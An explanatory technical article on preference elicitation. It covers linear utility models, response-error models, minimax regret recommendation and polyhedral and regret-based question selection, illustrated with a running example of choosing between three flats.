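# Bayesian and set-based uncertainty in learning a user's utility, and information gain as a rule for choosing questions

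## The problem of recommending with partly known preferences

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, usually so that software can choose or recommend something for them. Economists, operations researchers, marketing researchers and computer scientists all work on it; the marketing version is called conjoint analysis. Most of them represent the user's preferences by a utility function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the user likes better. With the whole function, a system could recommend the available option with the highest number. A real system has only a few answers, so its designers have to decide what it should recommend based on those answers and which question it should ask next.

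### Why the whole function stays out of reach

A product with ten attributes and five possible levels of each comes in almost ten million versions, too many to ask a user about one by one, so a recommender has to assume something about the shape of the utility function. A weak assumption does not help much. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, assumed only that more of a good thing is never worse. They proved that finding the exact best outcome for two such users together can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If utility is a weighted sum of the attributes, their lower bound on the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of attributes and to the logarithm of the accuracy wanted, and existing algorithms come close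 to that bound.

Some people quit after even a modest number of questions. Zilberstein and colleagues asked volunteers to compare pairs of outcomes for the US heart transplant system, each described by six measures such as survival on the waiting list. The 26 people who finished needed about 40 questions on average (range 17 to 74), while another 22 gave up after an average of 8.3. The evidence on fatigue is more reassuring for those who continue. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) gives the usual length of a conjoint experiment as 5 to 10 questions and cites a 2018 experiment that went up to 30 with robust results. *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a Swedish experiment on beef buying with 22 choices per person, cites a review of five earlier studies that found no fatigue effect. So people's willingness to continue seems to limit the number of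 questions more than any decline in the quality of their answers.

People also contradict themselves. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same participants, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time on pairs that divided opinion, and almost never on easy pairs. In a similar study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time. For choices between gambles, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite an average consistency of 75 to 85%.

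Sometimes a person's preferences form a cycle, which no utility function can fit. One participant in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) preferred a budget split of 25-50-25 to one of 42-32-26, preferred 42-32-26 to 25-32-43, and then preferred 25-32-43 to 25-50-25. Such cycles were rare in the study, where 69 of the 76 participants produced none within any group of related comparisons.

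Luckily a good recommendation seldom needs the whole function. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, point out that a user's feelings about options that nobody can supply are beside the point, as are fine distinctions among options already known to be worse than some other. And the last bit of improvement may not repay the effort of getting it. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, builds this into the mathematics by giving every question a cost, which stands for the user's time and mental effort. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of step-by-step decisions in which some relevant fact, here the utility function, stays hidden.)

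### Linear utility and three flats

The usual assumption is that utility is linear. Write x for the list of an option's scores on its d attributes, and w for the list of weights that the user puts on those attributes. Then

u(x; w) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

Anyone can look up an option's scores, but the weights depend on the user, so the system has to learn them.

Comparisons cannot reveal the overall size of the weights, because weights of (7, 3) and (0.7, 0.3) rank every pair of options the same way. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore fix the scale by convention, either making the weights add up to 1 or giving the weight vector length 1. Fixing the scale also makes it possible to interpret a loss of utility. If each attribute runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, a loss of 0.1 is a tenth of the difference in utility between an option that is worst on every attribute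 and one that is best on every attribute.

A linear utility cannot represent a tenant who cares about low rent only if the commute is under an hour. Zilberstein and colleagues tested the linearity assumption by asking each participant ten more random comparisons. The learned utilities predicted 80% of the answers that stated a definite preference, or 93.6% if misses of at most 0.1 in utility count as correct. People often change their own answers, so some of the remaining 20% is probably inconsistency, which no other formula would remove. Much of the theory does not need linearity, which matters mostly for fast computation. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) requires only that u has a known form, completed by some list of parameters w.

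As a running example, suppose someone is choosing between three flats and cares about a short commute and a low rent. The weights on these two criteria add up to 1, so a single number w between 0 and 1 determines both. The short commute has weight w and the low rent has weight 1 − w.

| Flat | Short commute | Low rent | Utility | Best flat when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w | w is above 0.6 |
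| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | w is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | w is below 0.4 |

Flat B is a compromise. Its utility is 0.6 for every user, whatever the weight.

### Questions and the answers people give

A comparison question asks which of two options the user prefers, and a choice question asks which of k options the user prefers. Other kinds include the standard gamble, which asks whether the user would swap a sure outcome for a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Viappiani and Boutilier consider such questions hard for users to answer.

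If the user's answers are right, each one gives an inequality on the weights. Comparing A with C tests whether w > 0.5, because a user who prefers A to C has w > 1 − w. Comparing A with B tests whether w > 0.6. Choosing one option from k gives k − 1 inequalities, because the user prefers the chosen option to each of the others.

The response model gives the probability of each answer, right or wrong, for a user with weights w. In the simplest model, the error-free model, the user picks the option with the highest utility with probability 1. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) explicitly assumes that one true utility function exists and that the user's answers and their recording are free of error.

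The constant-error model allows for slips. With k options on display, the user picks each option other than the best with the same small probability β, which must be less than 1/k, so that

P(the user picks the best option) = 1 − (k − 1)β.

Under this model, the user answers a comparison question wrongly with probability β, no matter how close the two options are. Boutilier's 2002 model is similar, but it has one fixed rate for wrongly saying yes and another for wrongly saying no.

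In the logistic model, errors become likelier as the options come closer in utility. For a choice from a set S,

P(the user picks x) = e^(γu(x; w)) / Σ e^(γu(y; w)), summing over all y in S,

and for a comparison of x with y this reduces to

P(the user picks x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ[u(x; w) − u(y; w)])).

The number γ measures how reliable the user is. The user errs about 27% of the time when the utilities differ by 1/γ, and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5/γ. As γ grows without limit, the model approaches the error-free one. Chen and Liu explain that the logistic formula follows if a random disturbance shifts the utility of each option at the moment of choosing and the user takes whichever option then looks better. The disturbances must be independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a slightly heavier tail than the normal curve. The formula also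 gives a second reason to fix the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight has the same effect on the answers as doubling γ, so without a convention nobody could distinguish strong preferences from careful answering.

A user with w = 0.7 values A at 0.7, B at 0.6 and C at 0.3. A constant-error model with β = 0.1 predicts a 10% chance that this user answers wrongly, whether the question compares A with B or A with C. The logistic model with γ = 10 predicts a 27% chance for A against B and under 2% for A against C.

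The repeated-question studies favour the logistic pattern. In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, participants' answers were about 99% stable on the easy pairs and around 86 to 88% stable on the controversial ones. A single error rate cannot produce this difference. Keswani and colleagues used each participant's other answers to estimate how close a comparison was for that participant, and found that stability fell as comparisons got closer. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, subjects who were given a second choice between gambles to which they had been nearly indifferent chose as before 70.8% of the time. If both answers had the same independent chance β of error, they would agree with probability 1 − 2β(1 − β), so this figure corresponds to an error rate of about 18%.

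All three models treat w as fixed, but it may change over time. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate decision model to each session, and the predictions of these models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some of what looks like error may therefore be people changing their minds.

### A loop, two kinds of belief and two aims

Nearly every method follows the same loop, which Viappiani and Boutilier set out in general form. The system starts with a belief about the weights, asks a question and updates the belief based on the answer. It repeats this until a stopping condition holds, then recommends the best option under its final belief. The system may stop by its own rule, such as when the remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold. The user may also leave once they have seen enough, which is one reason to have a decent recommendation ready after every answer.

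In the flats example, the loop can end after one question. At the start, w could be anything from 0 to 1. The system asks the user to compare A with B, and the user picks A. If answers are error-free, w must be above 0.6, so A is the best flat and the system needs no more questions.

The belief can take two forms. In the set-based framework, it is the feasible set, which contains all the weights consistent with the answers so far. The system guards against the worst case in this set, usually by minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest maximum loss relative to the best option. In the Bayesian framework, the belief is a probability distribution over the weights. The system updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each answer and recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

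A separate decision is whether questions should pin down the weights or improve the recommendation. In the flats example, once the user has picked A over B, the recommendation is settled, but w could still lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1. Viappiani and Boutilier would stop there, since they see no point in reducing uncertainty for its own sake. Zilberstein and colleagues have a reason to continue, because they want weights for designing an organ allocation policy, and the achievable policies change with the patients, the supply of donors and medical practice. Weights learned once can be applied to options that turn up later, such as a new flat D, which could not be evaluated from the recommendation of flat A alone.

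Crossing the two kinds of belief with the two aims gives four ways to score a question.

| Belief | Aim: pin down the weights | Aim: improve the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set | Shrink the feasible set | Reduce minimax regret |
| Probability distribution | Expected information gain | Expected value of information |

Expected information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the distribution over weights, and expected value of information is the expected rise in the utility of the final recommendation. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no matter in which yes has probability p, it takes the form of the binary entropy

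h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

measured in bits. A fair coin has h(0.5) = 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no matter can have, and a certainty has 0. If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, flat B is the best flat with probability 0.2, and the uncertainty about whether it is the best comes to h(0.2) = 0.722 bits.

The evidence on these four points comes from proofs, simulations and experiments with people. Proofs establish exactly what a rule guarantees, but only for users who behave as the response model assumes. Simulations test the rules on artificial users whose true weights the researcher knows, so the researcher can measure how quickly the estimates under each rule approach those weights. However, artificial users answer by formula, and the formula may happen to suit one of the rules. Experiments with people test whether any advantage holds when users are inconsistent and impatient.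 Nobody knows these users' true weights, so researchers judge a rule by how well it predicts their later answers or choices.

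## Set-based uncertainty and recommendation by minimax regret

### Answers as inequalities

As the flats showed, each error-free answer gives an inequality on the weights. With linear utility, a user who prefers option x to option y must have

w·(x − y) ≥ 0.

The system knows the scores of both options, so this is a linear inequality in the unknown weights. It rules out all weights on one side of a flat boundary. It allows equality because the user may be indifferent. The weights that satisfy every such inequality form the feasible set, W. Since no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1, W is a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces and corners.

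With two attributes, W is an interval, such as 0.5 to 1 for a user who prefers flat A to flat C. With three attributes, the possible weights form a triangle whose corners represent users who care about only one attribute, and a comparison can cut the triangle along a straight line. A comparison rules out no weights if x is at least as good as y on every attribute, because the inequality was true for all the weights before the user answered.

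Users can also make direct statements about the weights. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, list several kinds that give linear inequalities, for instance that one attribute matters at least as much as another, that it matters at least twice as much, or that an attribute's weight lies in some range. A statement such as "cost is among the three most important attributes" is harder to handle, because the weights that satisfy it may not form a single polyhedron.

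Much of this work dates from the 1980s. *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty* (White, Sage and Dozono, 1984) uses sets to describe both weights and scores, narrows down the weights using the user's stated preferences among options, and gives procedures for finding contradictory statements. *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support* (Sage and White, 1984) describes software that accepted a range for a weight, such as 0.2 to 0.4, and computed which options were better than others throughout the range. *A Method of Multiattribute Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (Weber, 1985) derives a set of utility functions from people's overall ratings of hypothetical options. *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Hazen, 1986) examines, for such a set,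 whether the user's statements are consistent, whether one option beats another under all the remaining weights (dominance), and whether a given option is the best under at least some of them (potential optimality).

Dominance can shorten the list of options, but it often leaves several. Wang and Boutilier (2003) report in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* that researchers in this tradition often kept refining the constraints until they could prove one option best. A system that has to recommend something sooner needs a rule for choosing among the remaining options. One such rule is minimax regret, usually credited to Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*. Savage's decision maker was uncertain about the state of the world, whereas here the decision maker is the system, which is uncertain about the user. Wang and Boutilier thought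 that decision analysts had not yet applied the rule to this kind of uncertainty, although Salo and Hämäläinen had proposed it in 2001 under the name "maximum loss of value".

### From regret to minimax regret

Viappiani and Boutilier build up the rule in steps. The regret of option x for a user with known weights w is the utility that the user loses by getting x instead of the best option:

R(x; w) = max over y of u(y; w) − u(x; w).

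Regret here is a measure of loss, not an emotion, and it is 0 if x is the user's best option.

When the system knows only that w lies in W, it can compare x with one rival y at a time and look for the weights that make x look worst. This gives the pairwise maximum regret:

PMR(x, y; W) = max over w in W of [u(y; w) − u(x; w)].

If this number is negative, x beats y for every user in the set, which is dominance again. The maximum regret of x is its pairwise maximum regret against the most damaging rival:

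MR(x; W) = max over y of PMR(x, y; W).

Finally, the minimax regret of the whole set is the smallest maximum regret that any option achieves:

MMR(W) = min over x of MR(x; W).

The system recommends an option that achieves this minimum. The problem can be seen as a game in which the system picks an option, and then an opponent picks the user's weights and an alternative option to maximize the regret.

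Before the user has answered anything, w can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the three flats compare as follows.

| Recommended flat | Worst loss against A | Worst loss against B | Worst loss against C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 (at w = 0) | 1 (at w = 0) | 1 |
| B | 0.4 (at w = 1) | 0 | 0.4 (at w = 0) | 0.4 |
| C | 1 (at w = 1) | 0.6 (at w = 1) | 0 | 1 |

The system recommends flat B because it has the smallest maximum regret. Nobody can lose more than 0.4 with B, but someone who cared only about rent would lose the whole difference between the worst possible flat and the best if the system recommended A.

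### Computing it, even with billions of options

All the losses in the table occur at an end of the interval because, for a fixed pair of options, the loss w·(y − x) is a linear function of the weights. W is a polyhedron, and a linear function on a polyhedron always reaches its maximum at some corner. Finding that maximum is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

The regret of x is harder to maximise over w directly, because the best rival changes from one part of W to another. Comparing x with one rival at a time avoids this difficulty, and it gives the same result because the two maximisations, over rivals and over w, can be done in either order. Wang and Boutilier solve one linear program for each ordered pair of options, find the largest value for each option, and then take the smallest of these largest values. This requires 6 programs for three flats and 999,000 for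 a thousand.

Utility can be nonlinear in the unknown parameters even when it is a sum over attributes. Suppose the system is unsure both how much commuting matters and how good the user considers a 40-minute commute. The utility then contains a product of these two unknowns. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, show that the pairwise step can then become a quadratic program, which is generally harder to solve than a linear one.

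Checking every pair is hopeless for products that customers configure from parts. Boutilier and colleagues tested a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible configurations. They used constraint generation, a standard technique in operations research, which relies on the fact that only a few rivals usually matter. It works like this:

1. Start a short list of rivals with any one option.
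2. Find the option with the smallest maximum regret against the rivals on the list. Call that regret m. Since the list leaves out most rivals, the true minimax regret is at least m.
3. Find the rival, among all the options, that causes this option the most regret. Call that regret r. The true minimax regret is at most r, because the option in hand already achieves r.
4. If r is larger than m, add the new rival to the list and go back to step 2. If the two are equal, the option is the right recommendation.

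In the flats example, suppose the list starts with A. Flat A has no regret against itself, so m = 0, but its regret against its worst rival, C, is r = 1. Once C is added to the list, B has the lowest maximum regret against A and C, with m = 0.4. B's maximum regret against all rivals is also 0.4, so the procedure stops without adding B to the list.

Steps 2 and 3 use integer programs, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, to search over options without listing them. The car-rental problem took 15 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time and needed only 63 rivals. A house-buying problem with about 48 million configurations took half a second and needed seven rivals. Boutilier and colleagues attribute the short lists of rivals largely to the structure of the utility functions, which were sums of terms that each involved only a few attributes.

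The procedure may have to list every option before it finishes, and in random test problems its running time grew exponentially with the number of attributes. But it can stop early and still report that the minimax regret lies between m and r. It can also keep its list of rivals from one question to the next, since a single answer rarely changes the problem much.

The feasible sets in these tests came from separate upper and lower limits on each utility parameter. Comparison answers constrain the parameters jointly, so step 3 has to search for the worst rival and the worst utility function at the same time. Boutilier and colleagues show how to write this search as a mixed integer program too.

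### More answers never weaken the guarantee

Suppose that a new answer shrinks the feasible set from W to a smaller set W′. The maximum regret of any option over W′ is a maximum over fewer weights, so it cannot be higher than before. Now let x* be the option that the system would have recommended before the answer. Then

MMR(W′) ≤ MR(x*; W′) ≤ MR(x*; W) = MMR(W).

The first inequality holds because MMR(W′) is the smallest maximum regret of any option, including x*. The second holds because removing weights cannot increase the maximum regret of x*. So minimax regret cannot rise after an answer. The proof requires only that the list of options is fixed and that answers never add weights, so utility need not be linear.

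Minimax regret gives a stopping rule. The user's true weights are in W, so the user's loss from the recommended option is at most MMR(W). The designer chooses a tolerance, and the system asks questions until minimax regret is no higher than that. With a tolerance of 0, it continues until one option is certain to be the best. In the flats example, once a user has preferred A to C, the maximum regret of A is 0.1. If a loss of that size is acceptable, the system can recommend A and stop, even though B would be slightly better for the user if the true w were 0.55.

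The guaranteed bound on the user's loss never rises, but the actual loss can. Take the same user, with w = 0.55, and suppose the system first asks for a comparison of A with B. The user prefers B, so W becomes 0 to 0.6. The maximum regret of B is still 0.4, since the user might care only about rent, while that of C has dropped from 1 to 0.2. The system therefore switches its recommendation from B to C, just after the user has chosen B over A. The bound has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, but the actual loss has risen from 0 to 0.15. A further comparison of B with C would correct this. The choice of first question therefore matters, and regret can guide it.

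The guarantee also depends on error-free answers. One wrong answer can remove the user's true weights from W, and the regret bound may then not hold for that user.

The recommendation can also depend on how the weights are scaled, because minimax regret compares losses under different weight vectors. Suppose all we know is that w is at most 0.68. If the weights add up to 1, C has a maximum regret of 0.36 and B has 0.4, so the system recommends C. If the weight vector has length 1 instead, C's maximum regret rises to 0.48 while B's stays at 0.4, so the system recommends B. This is a reason to choose a scale on which a loss of 0.1 means something similar for different users. It is not a reason to prefer a probabilistic rule, since averaging utilities over different weight vectors raises the same issue.

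### Maximin utility

Maximin utility is a simpler cautious rule that recommends the option with the highest minimum utility over the feasible set. When w can be anywhere from 0 to 1, it recommends B, as minimax regret does, because B is always worth 0.6 to the user, while A and C could each be worth 0.

The two rules recommend different options once the user has preferred B to A. With w between 0 and 0.6, the lowest utility is 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, so maximin recommends B, while minimax regret recommends C. Maximin guarantees a level of utility but does not account for the fact that a user who cares only about rent could have had 1 instead of 0.6. Minimax regret limits the shortfall from what the user could have had. If the purpose is to match the user's preferences as closely as the available options allow, regret seems the better measure. Maximin makes more sense when the user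 must not fall below some minimum.

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, develop methods for both rules and apply them to a Los Angeles agency's choice of policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. They find that the best questions depend on which rule will produce the recommendation, so a designer has to choose the rule before the questioning begins.

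Maximin has one clear advantage, which is that an option's lowest utility depends on that option alone, while its regret depends on what else is available. Salo and Hämäläinen give an example with two attributes and no information about the weights. Option 1 scores 0.4 and 0.6, and option 2 scores 0.6 and 0.3. Their maximum regrets are 0.2 and 0.3, so minimax regret recommends option 1. Adding a third option with scores of 0.8 and 0.1 changes the maximum regrets to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The rule now recommends option 2, even though the added option ranks last.

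Many decision theorists regard such reversals as a serious flaw. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, disagrees, arguing that a decision maker needs a reasonable choice from the options actually available and need not be consistent across hypothetical lists. This is fairly convincing for a single decision, but less so for a website whose listings change every day, where a user may well see the recommendation switch between two flats already listed because somebody has advertised a third.

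### The objection from extreme weights

The most common complaint about minimax regret is that it is too cautious. The corners of the feasible set determine every maximum regret, so the recommendation would stay the same even if nearly all users had utilities near the middle of the set.

In the earlier example of the user who prefers B to A, records might show that 95% of such users have a w between 0.5 and 0.6. For them, B is better than C by 0.1 to 0.2. For the other 5%, C is better by at most 0.4. On average, B is therefore better by at least 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.075. Minimax regret still recommends C, because the user could have w = 0.

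The designer could rule out the implausible weights. If w must be at least 0.3, the maximum regret of B falls to 0.1 and the system recommends B. But the bound no longer holds for users with w below 0.3. A user with w = 0.1 would have a regret of 0.3 from getting B, three times the supposed maximum.

Boutilier and colleagues reply that designers often lack the kind of records used in this example. They argue that a reasonable prior over the utility functions of a wide range of users is hard to construct and compute with, whereas limits on the weights are easier to obtain. Vayanos and colleagues likewise choose a polyhedron partly to avoid estimating a distribution and performing difficult Bayesian updates. Also, because an average loss cannot exceed the largest loss, the expected loss from the minimax recommendation is at most MMR(W) for any prior over W. In the example, users lose no more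 than 0.2 on average with C, although they would lose less with B.

Some users want the guarantee for its own sake. Boutilier and colleagues mention procurement clients who did not want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds of doing so were low, and who wanted a firm limit on how much they could have saved by answering more questions. A buyer who makes one large purchase and gets a bad result is little helped by a method that does well on average.

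The evidence is less favourable to minimax regret when the goal is low average loss. Salo and Hämäläinen report simulations in which rules that use values from the middle of the feasible range tended to lose less on average than the other rules. They point out that the test may have favoured these rules, because the simulated ranges extended equally far, in ratio terms, on either side of the true value.

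A system can recommend by a rule other than minimax regret and still compute maximum regret as a guarantee. Salo and Hämäläinen suggest this for people who object to rank reversals, with maximum regret helping the user decide whether to go on answering questions. It would also work for people who find minimax regret too cautious. In the example with records, the system could recommend B because it is better on average, and tell the user that the loss could still be as high as 0.4.

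## Choosing questions that cut the feasible set

Each comparison cuts the feasible set along a boundary, so choosing a question means choosing where to cut. The designer can try to minimize either the size of the remaining set or the remaining regret.

In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2004), Toubia, Hauser and Simester proposed the best-known method for shrinking the set, which adapts each choice question to the same person's earlier answers. Previous research had mostly adapted such questions using answers from other people, such as pretest participants.

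### Four criteria for a good cut

Nondominance requires that neither option be at least as good as the other on every attribute, because if one were, the user's answer would rule out no weights.

Feasibility means that the boundary should pass through the feasible set, so that either answer is possible. If someone has preferred flat A to flat C, their w is at least 0.5. Asking them to compare B with C would waste a question, because everyone with a w above 0.4 prefers B to C.

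Choice balance means that each answer should be about equally likely. If all the weights in the set are equally likely, the chance of each answer is the share of the set that it leaves. A cut into shares of p and 1 − p then leaves, on average, a share of

p² + (1 − p)².

If the probability of each answer equals its share of the feasible set, the expected fraction of the set left after a question is 0.5 for a cut that divides it in half and 0.82 for a cut that separates a tenth from the rest, so halving the set shrinks it fastest on average.

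Post-choice symmetry means that the set left after the answer should be about equally wide in every direction. Halving the set does not ensure this. Suppose the system knows the weight on commuting to within 0.4 and the weight on rent to within 0.1, so the feasible set is a 0.4 by 0.1 rectangle. Halving it across the long side leaves a rectangle of 0.2 by 0.1, and halving it lengthwise leaves one of 0.4 by 0.05. Ten lengthwise cuts in a row would reduce the area to less than a thousandth of the original, but the weight on commuting would still be uncertain by 0.4.

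That remaining length matters because the further the set extends in the direction of x − y, the more the difference in utility between two options, w·(x − y), can vary. A long thin set with almost no volume can therefore leave considerable uncertainty about which of two flats the user would prefer. For this reason, Toubia and colleagues want cuts that pass through the centre of the set at right angles to its longest axis.

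### From the shape of the set to a question

With two or three attributes, anyone could find such a cut on a drawing. With a dozen attributes, finding the longest line inside a polyhedron means listing all its corners and measuring the distances between them, which takes too long while a respondent is waiting. Toubia and colleagues use a fast approximation instead:

1. Find the analytic centre of the polyhedron. This is the point c that maximises the product of its distances to the faces. If the faces are given by inequalities aᵢ·w ≤ bᵢ, it is the point that maximises Σ log(bᵢ − aᵢ·w). A point close to any face does badly on this measure, so the centre lies well inside.
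2. Approximate the polyhedron by an ellipsoid, which is a stretched or flattened ball, centred on c. The mathematician Sonnevend found a formula for one that lies inside the polyhedron: all points w with (w − c)ᵀH(w − c) ≤ 1, where H = Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ / (bᵢ − aᵢ·c)². An enlarged copy of the same ellipsoid contains the whole polyhedron.
3. Find the longest axis of the ellipsoid. Its direction is the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue, which standard software computes almost instantly.
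4. Follow this axis from the centre in both directions until it meets the boundary of the polyhedron. The two meeting points are weight vectors, w¹ and w². They describe two imaginary users who both fit all the answers so far but have quite different preferences.
5. Build the best product for each imaginary user within a budget. For the user with weights w¹, this means choosing x to maximise w¹·x subject to c·x ≤ M, and likewise for w². The real user then compares the two products.

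Without the budget in step 5, both imaginary users would take the best level of every feature. The budget limits how much utility a product may have for a third imaginary user, whose weights are at the centre. Both products come close to this limit, so the central user is nearly indifferent between them and the cut passes close to the centre. The two users at the ends of the axis each prefer their own product, so they are on opposite sides of the cut.

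Choosing products under a budget is a knapsack problem, for which good algorithms exist. The software draws the budget M at random and draws again if both users get the same product. If 30 draws produce no usable question, the feasible set is probably small enough for practical purposes.

In the flats example, w can initially be anything from 0 to 1, so the centre is 0.5. The two imaginary users have w = 1 and w = 0. With any budget of 0.5 or more, one chooses flat A and the other chooses flat C. The system therefore asks the user to compare A with C, and the answer cuts the set exactly in half.

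If the user prefers A, then w lies between 0.5 and 1, and the centre of that range is 0.75. With a budget of at least 0.75, the imaginary user with w = 1 chooses A and the one with w = 0.5 chooses B. Comparing A with B cuts the set at 0.6 rather than nearer the centre, because there are only three flats to ask about. Marketing researchers have more freedom, since they can ask about products that nobody makes yet, but product features come in fixed levels, so their questions only approximate the geometrically ideal cuts.

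The method extends to choices among k options. With four options, the software takes the two longest axes, finds the four points where they meet the boundary, and builds a product for each. The user's choice then adds three inequalities.

Choice balance need not make questions hard for users to answer. Toubia and colleagues point out that the products are equally attractive only to a user at the centre of the set. Most users are some distance from the centre and have a definite preference. The system is unsure of their answer because it does not know where in the set they are.

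A more serious weakness is that the system can't detect wrong answers. Every question splits the feasible set, so whichever answer the user gives, some weights still fit everything they have said. After a mistake, the system therefore keeps refining the wrong part of the set. Toubia and colleagues partly deal with this by letting the researcher estimate the weights afterwards with a statistical method that allows for errors, although their algorithm still chooses questions as if answers were error-free.

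### Questions that reduce regret

The polyhedral method ignores which options the system could recommend, so it may keep asking questions after the recommendation is settled. Regret-based rules avoid such questions.

The simplest strategy needs almost no extra computation. Computing minimax regret already produces the option that the system would recommend and the rival that the imaginary opponent picks to cause the most regret. Boutilier and colleagues proposed the current-solution strategy, which asks the user to compare these two options. They reason that minimax regret is unlikely to fall unless the answer reveals something about the utility of at least one of them.

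Viappiani and Boutilier note that the current-solution strategy comes with no strong guarantee about how much regret will be left. A more direct rule is to compute the regret left after each possible answer and assume that the user gives the least helpful one. For a question q, the worst-case posterior regret is

WR(q; W) = max over answers r of MMR(W_r),

where W_r is the feasible set after answer r. The system asks the question for which this number is smallest. Before any questions, the minimax regret for the three flats is 0.4, and the possible comparisons reduce it as follows.

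| Comparison | Regret left if the user prefers the first | Regret left if the user prefers the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A with C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B with C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The worst-case rule compares A with C. The current-solution strategy instead compares B, which the system would currently recommend, with A or C, because the opponent can cause a regret of 0.4 with either one. This can leave twice as much regret as comparing A with C. Viappiani and Boutilier give a similar example with five options and an initial minimax regret of 0.5. In it, the current-solution question leaves a regret of up to 0.1, while the best comparison leaves at most 0.07.

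### A shortcut to the best question

The worst-case rule takes a lot of computation if the system checks every question. With a thousand options, there are 499,500 possible comparisons, each with two possible answers. Each answer requires solving 999,000 linear programs, so choosing one question takes about a trillion linear programs.

Viappiani and Boutilier got around this by supposing that the system recommends two options and the user takes the better one. The regret of a pair is the utility of the user's best option overall minus the utility of the better option in the pair. For A and C, regret is greatest at w = 0.5, where B is worth 0.6 and A and C are each worth 0.5, so the maximum regret is 0.1. For A and B, or for B and C, the maximum regret is 0.4.

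Their theorem is that the best pair to recommend is also a best pair to ask about, and that the two regrets are equal. In the flats example the pair is A and C, and the regret is 0.1 either way. The proof has two steps:

- Suppose the system asks the user to compare the options in a pair. After the answer, it could always recommend the option that the user has just chosen. The worst-case posterior regret of the question is therefore no larger than the maximum regret of the pair as a recommendation.
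- Now take any question and write down what the system would recommend after each answer. Offer these recommendations to the user as a new pair. A user who can pick freely from the new pair does at least as well as one who gets the option assigned to their answer. The maximum regret of the new pair is therefore no larger than the worst-case posterior regret of the original question.

It follows that the best pair to recommend is also an optimal question, because asking about it leaves no more regret than recommending it does, and no question can leave less. The theorem also holds for sets of more than two options if the answers are error-free. It removes much of the computation, because the system can search for a good set to recommend without working out what it would do after every answer to every question.

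The second step of the proof also gives a quick way to improve a question. If the current-solution question compares A with B, and the system would recommend A to a user who preferred A but C to a user who preferred B, then the improved question compares A with C. Repeating this replacement never increases the worst-case regret, though it can stop at a set that is not the best one.

### When every question seems useless

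The worst-case rule can get stuck. Suppose tenants also care about quiet, and there are four flats. The commuter's flat, the cheap flat and the quiet flat each score 1 on a different attribute and 0 on the other two. The fourth flat is a compromise that scores 0.6 on all three. With no information about the weights, the system recommends the compromise, which has a maximum regret of 0.4.

No single comparison is certain to reduce this regret, because each of the six possible comparisons has at least one answer that leaves it unchanged. For example, a user who prefers the commuter's flat to the cheap one may still care only about quiet, and the compromise could still be 0.4 worse than the best flat. A user who prefers the compromise to the commuter's flat may still care only about rent or only about quiet.

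Two questions together do help. The system can ask the user to compare the commuter's flat with the cheap flat, and then the winner with the quiet flat. The attribute on which the overall winner scores 1 must have a weight of at least a third, so the winner can be at most 0.6 − 0.333 = 0.267 worse than the compromise. A myopic rule does not find this plan because it scores each question as if it were the last.

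Wang and Boutilier encountered this problem with standard gambles. They first ranked questions by the average improvement over the two answers, but this rule could choose a question with only one possible answer, and then choose it again. They solved this by weighting each answer by its probability, assuming that all remaining utility functions are equally likely. For the four flats, the user prefers the commuter's flat to the compromise with probability 0.16, and that answer would reduce minimax regret from 0.4 to 0. The expected improvement is 0.064, which is small but enough for the system to keep asking questions.

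For standard gambles, Wang and Boutilier prove that some question has a positive expected improvement whenever minimax regret is above zero. They also prove that at least one answer to the question with the highest expected improvement reduces minimax regret. The probabilities affect only the choice of question, so if they are badly wrong, the user may have to answer more questions, but the bound on the user's loss is still valid.

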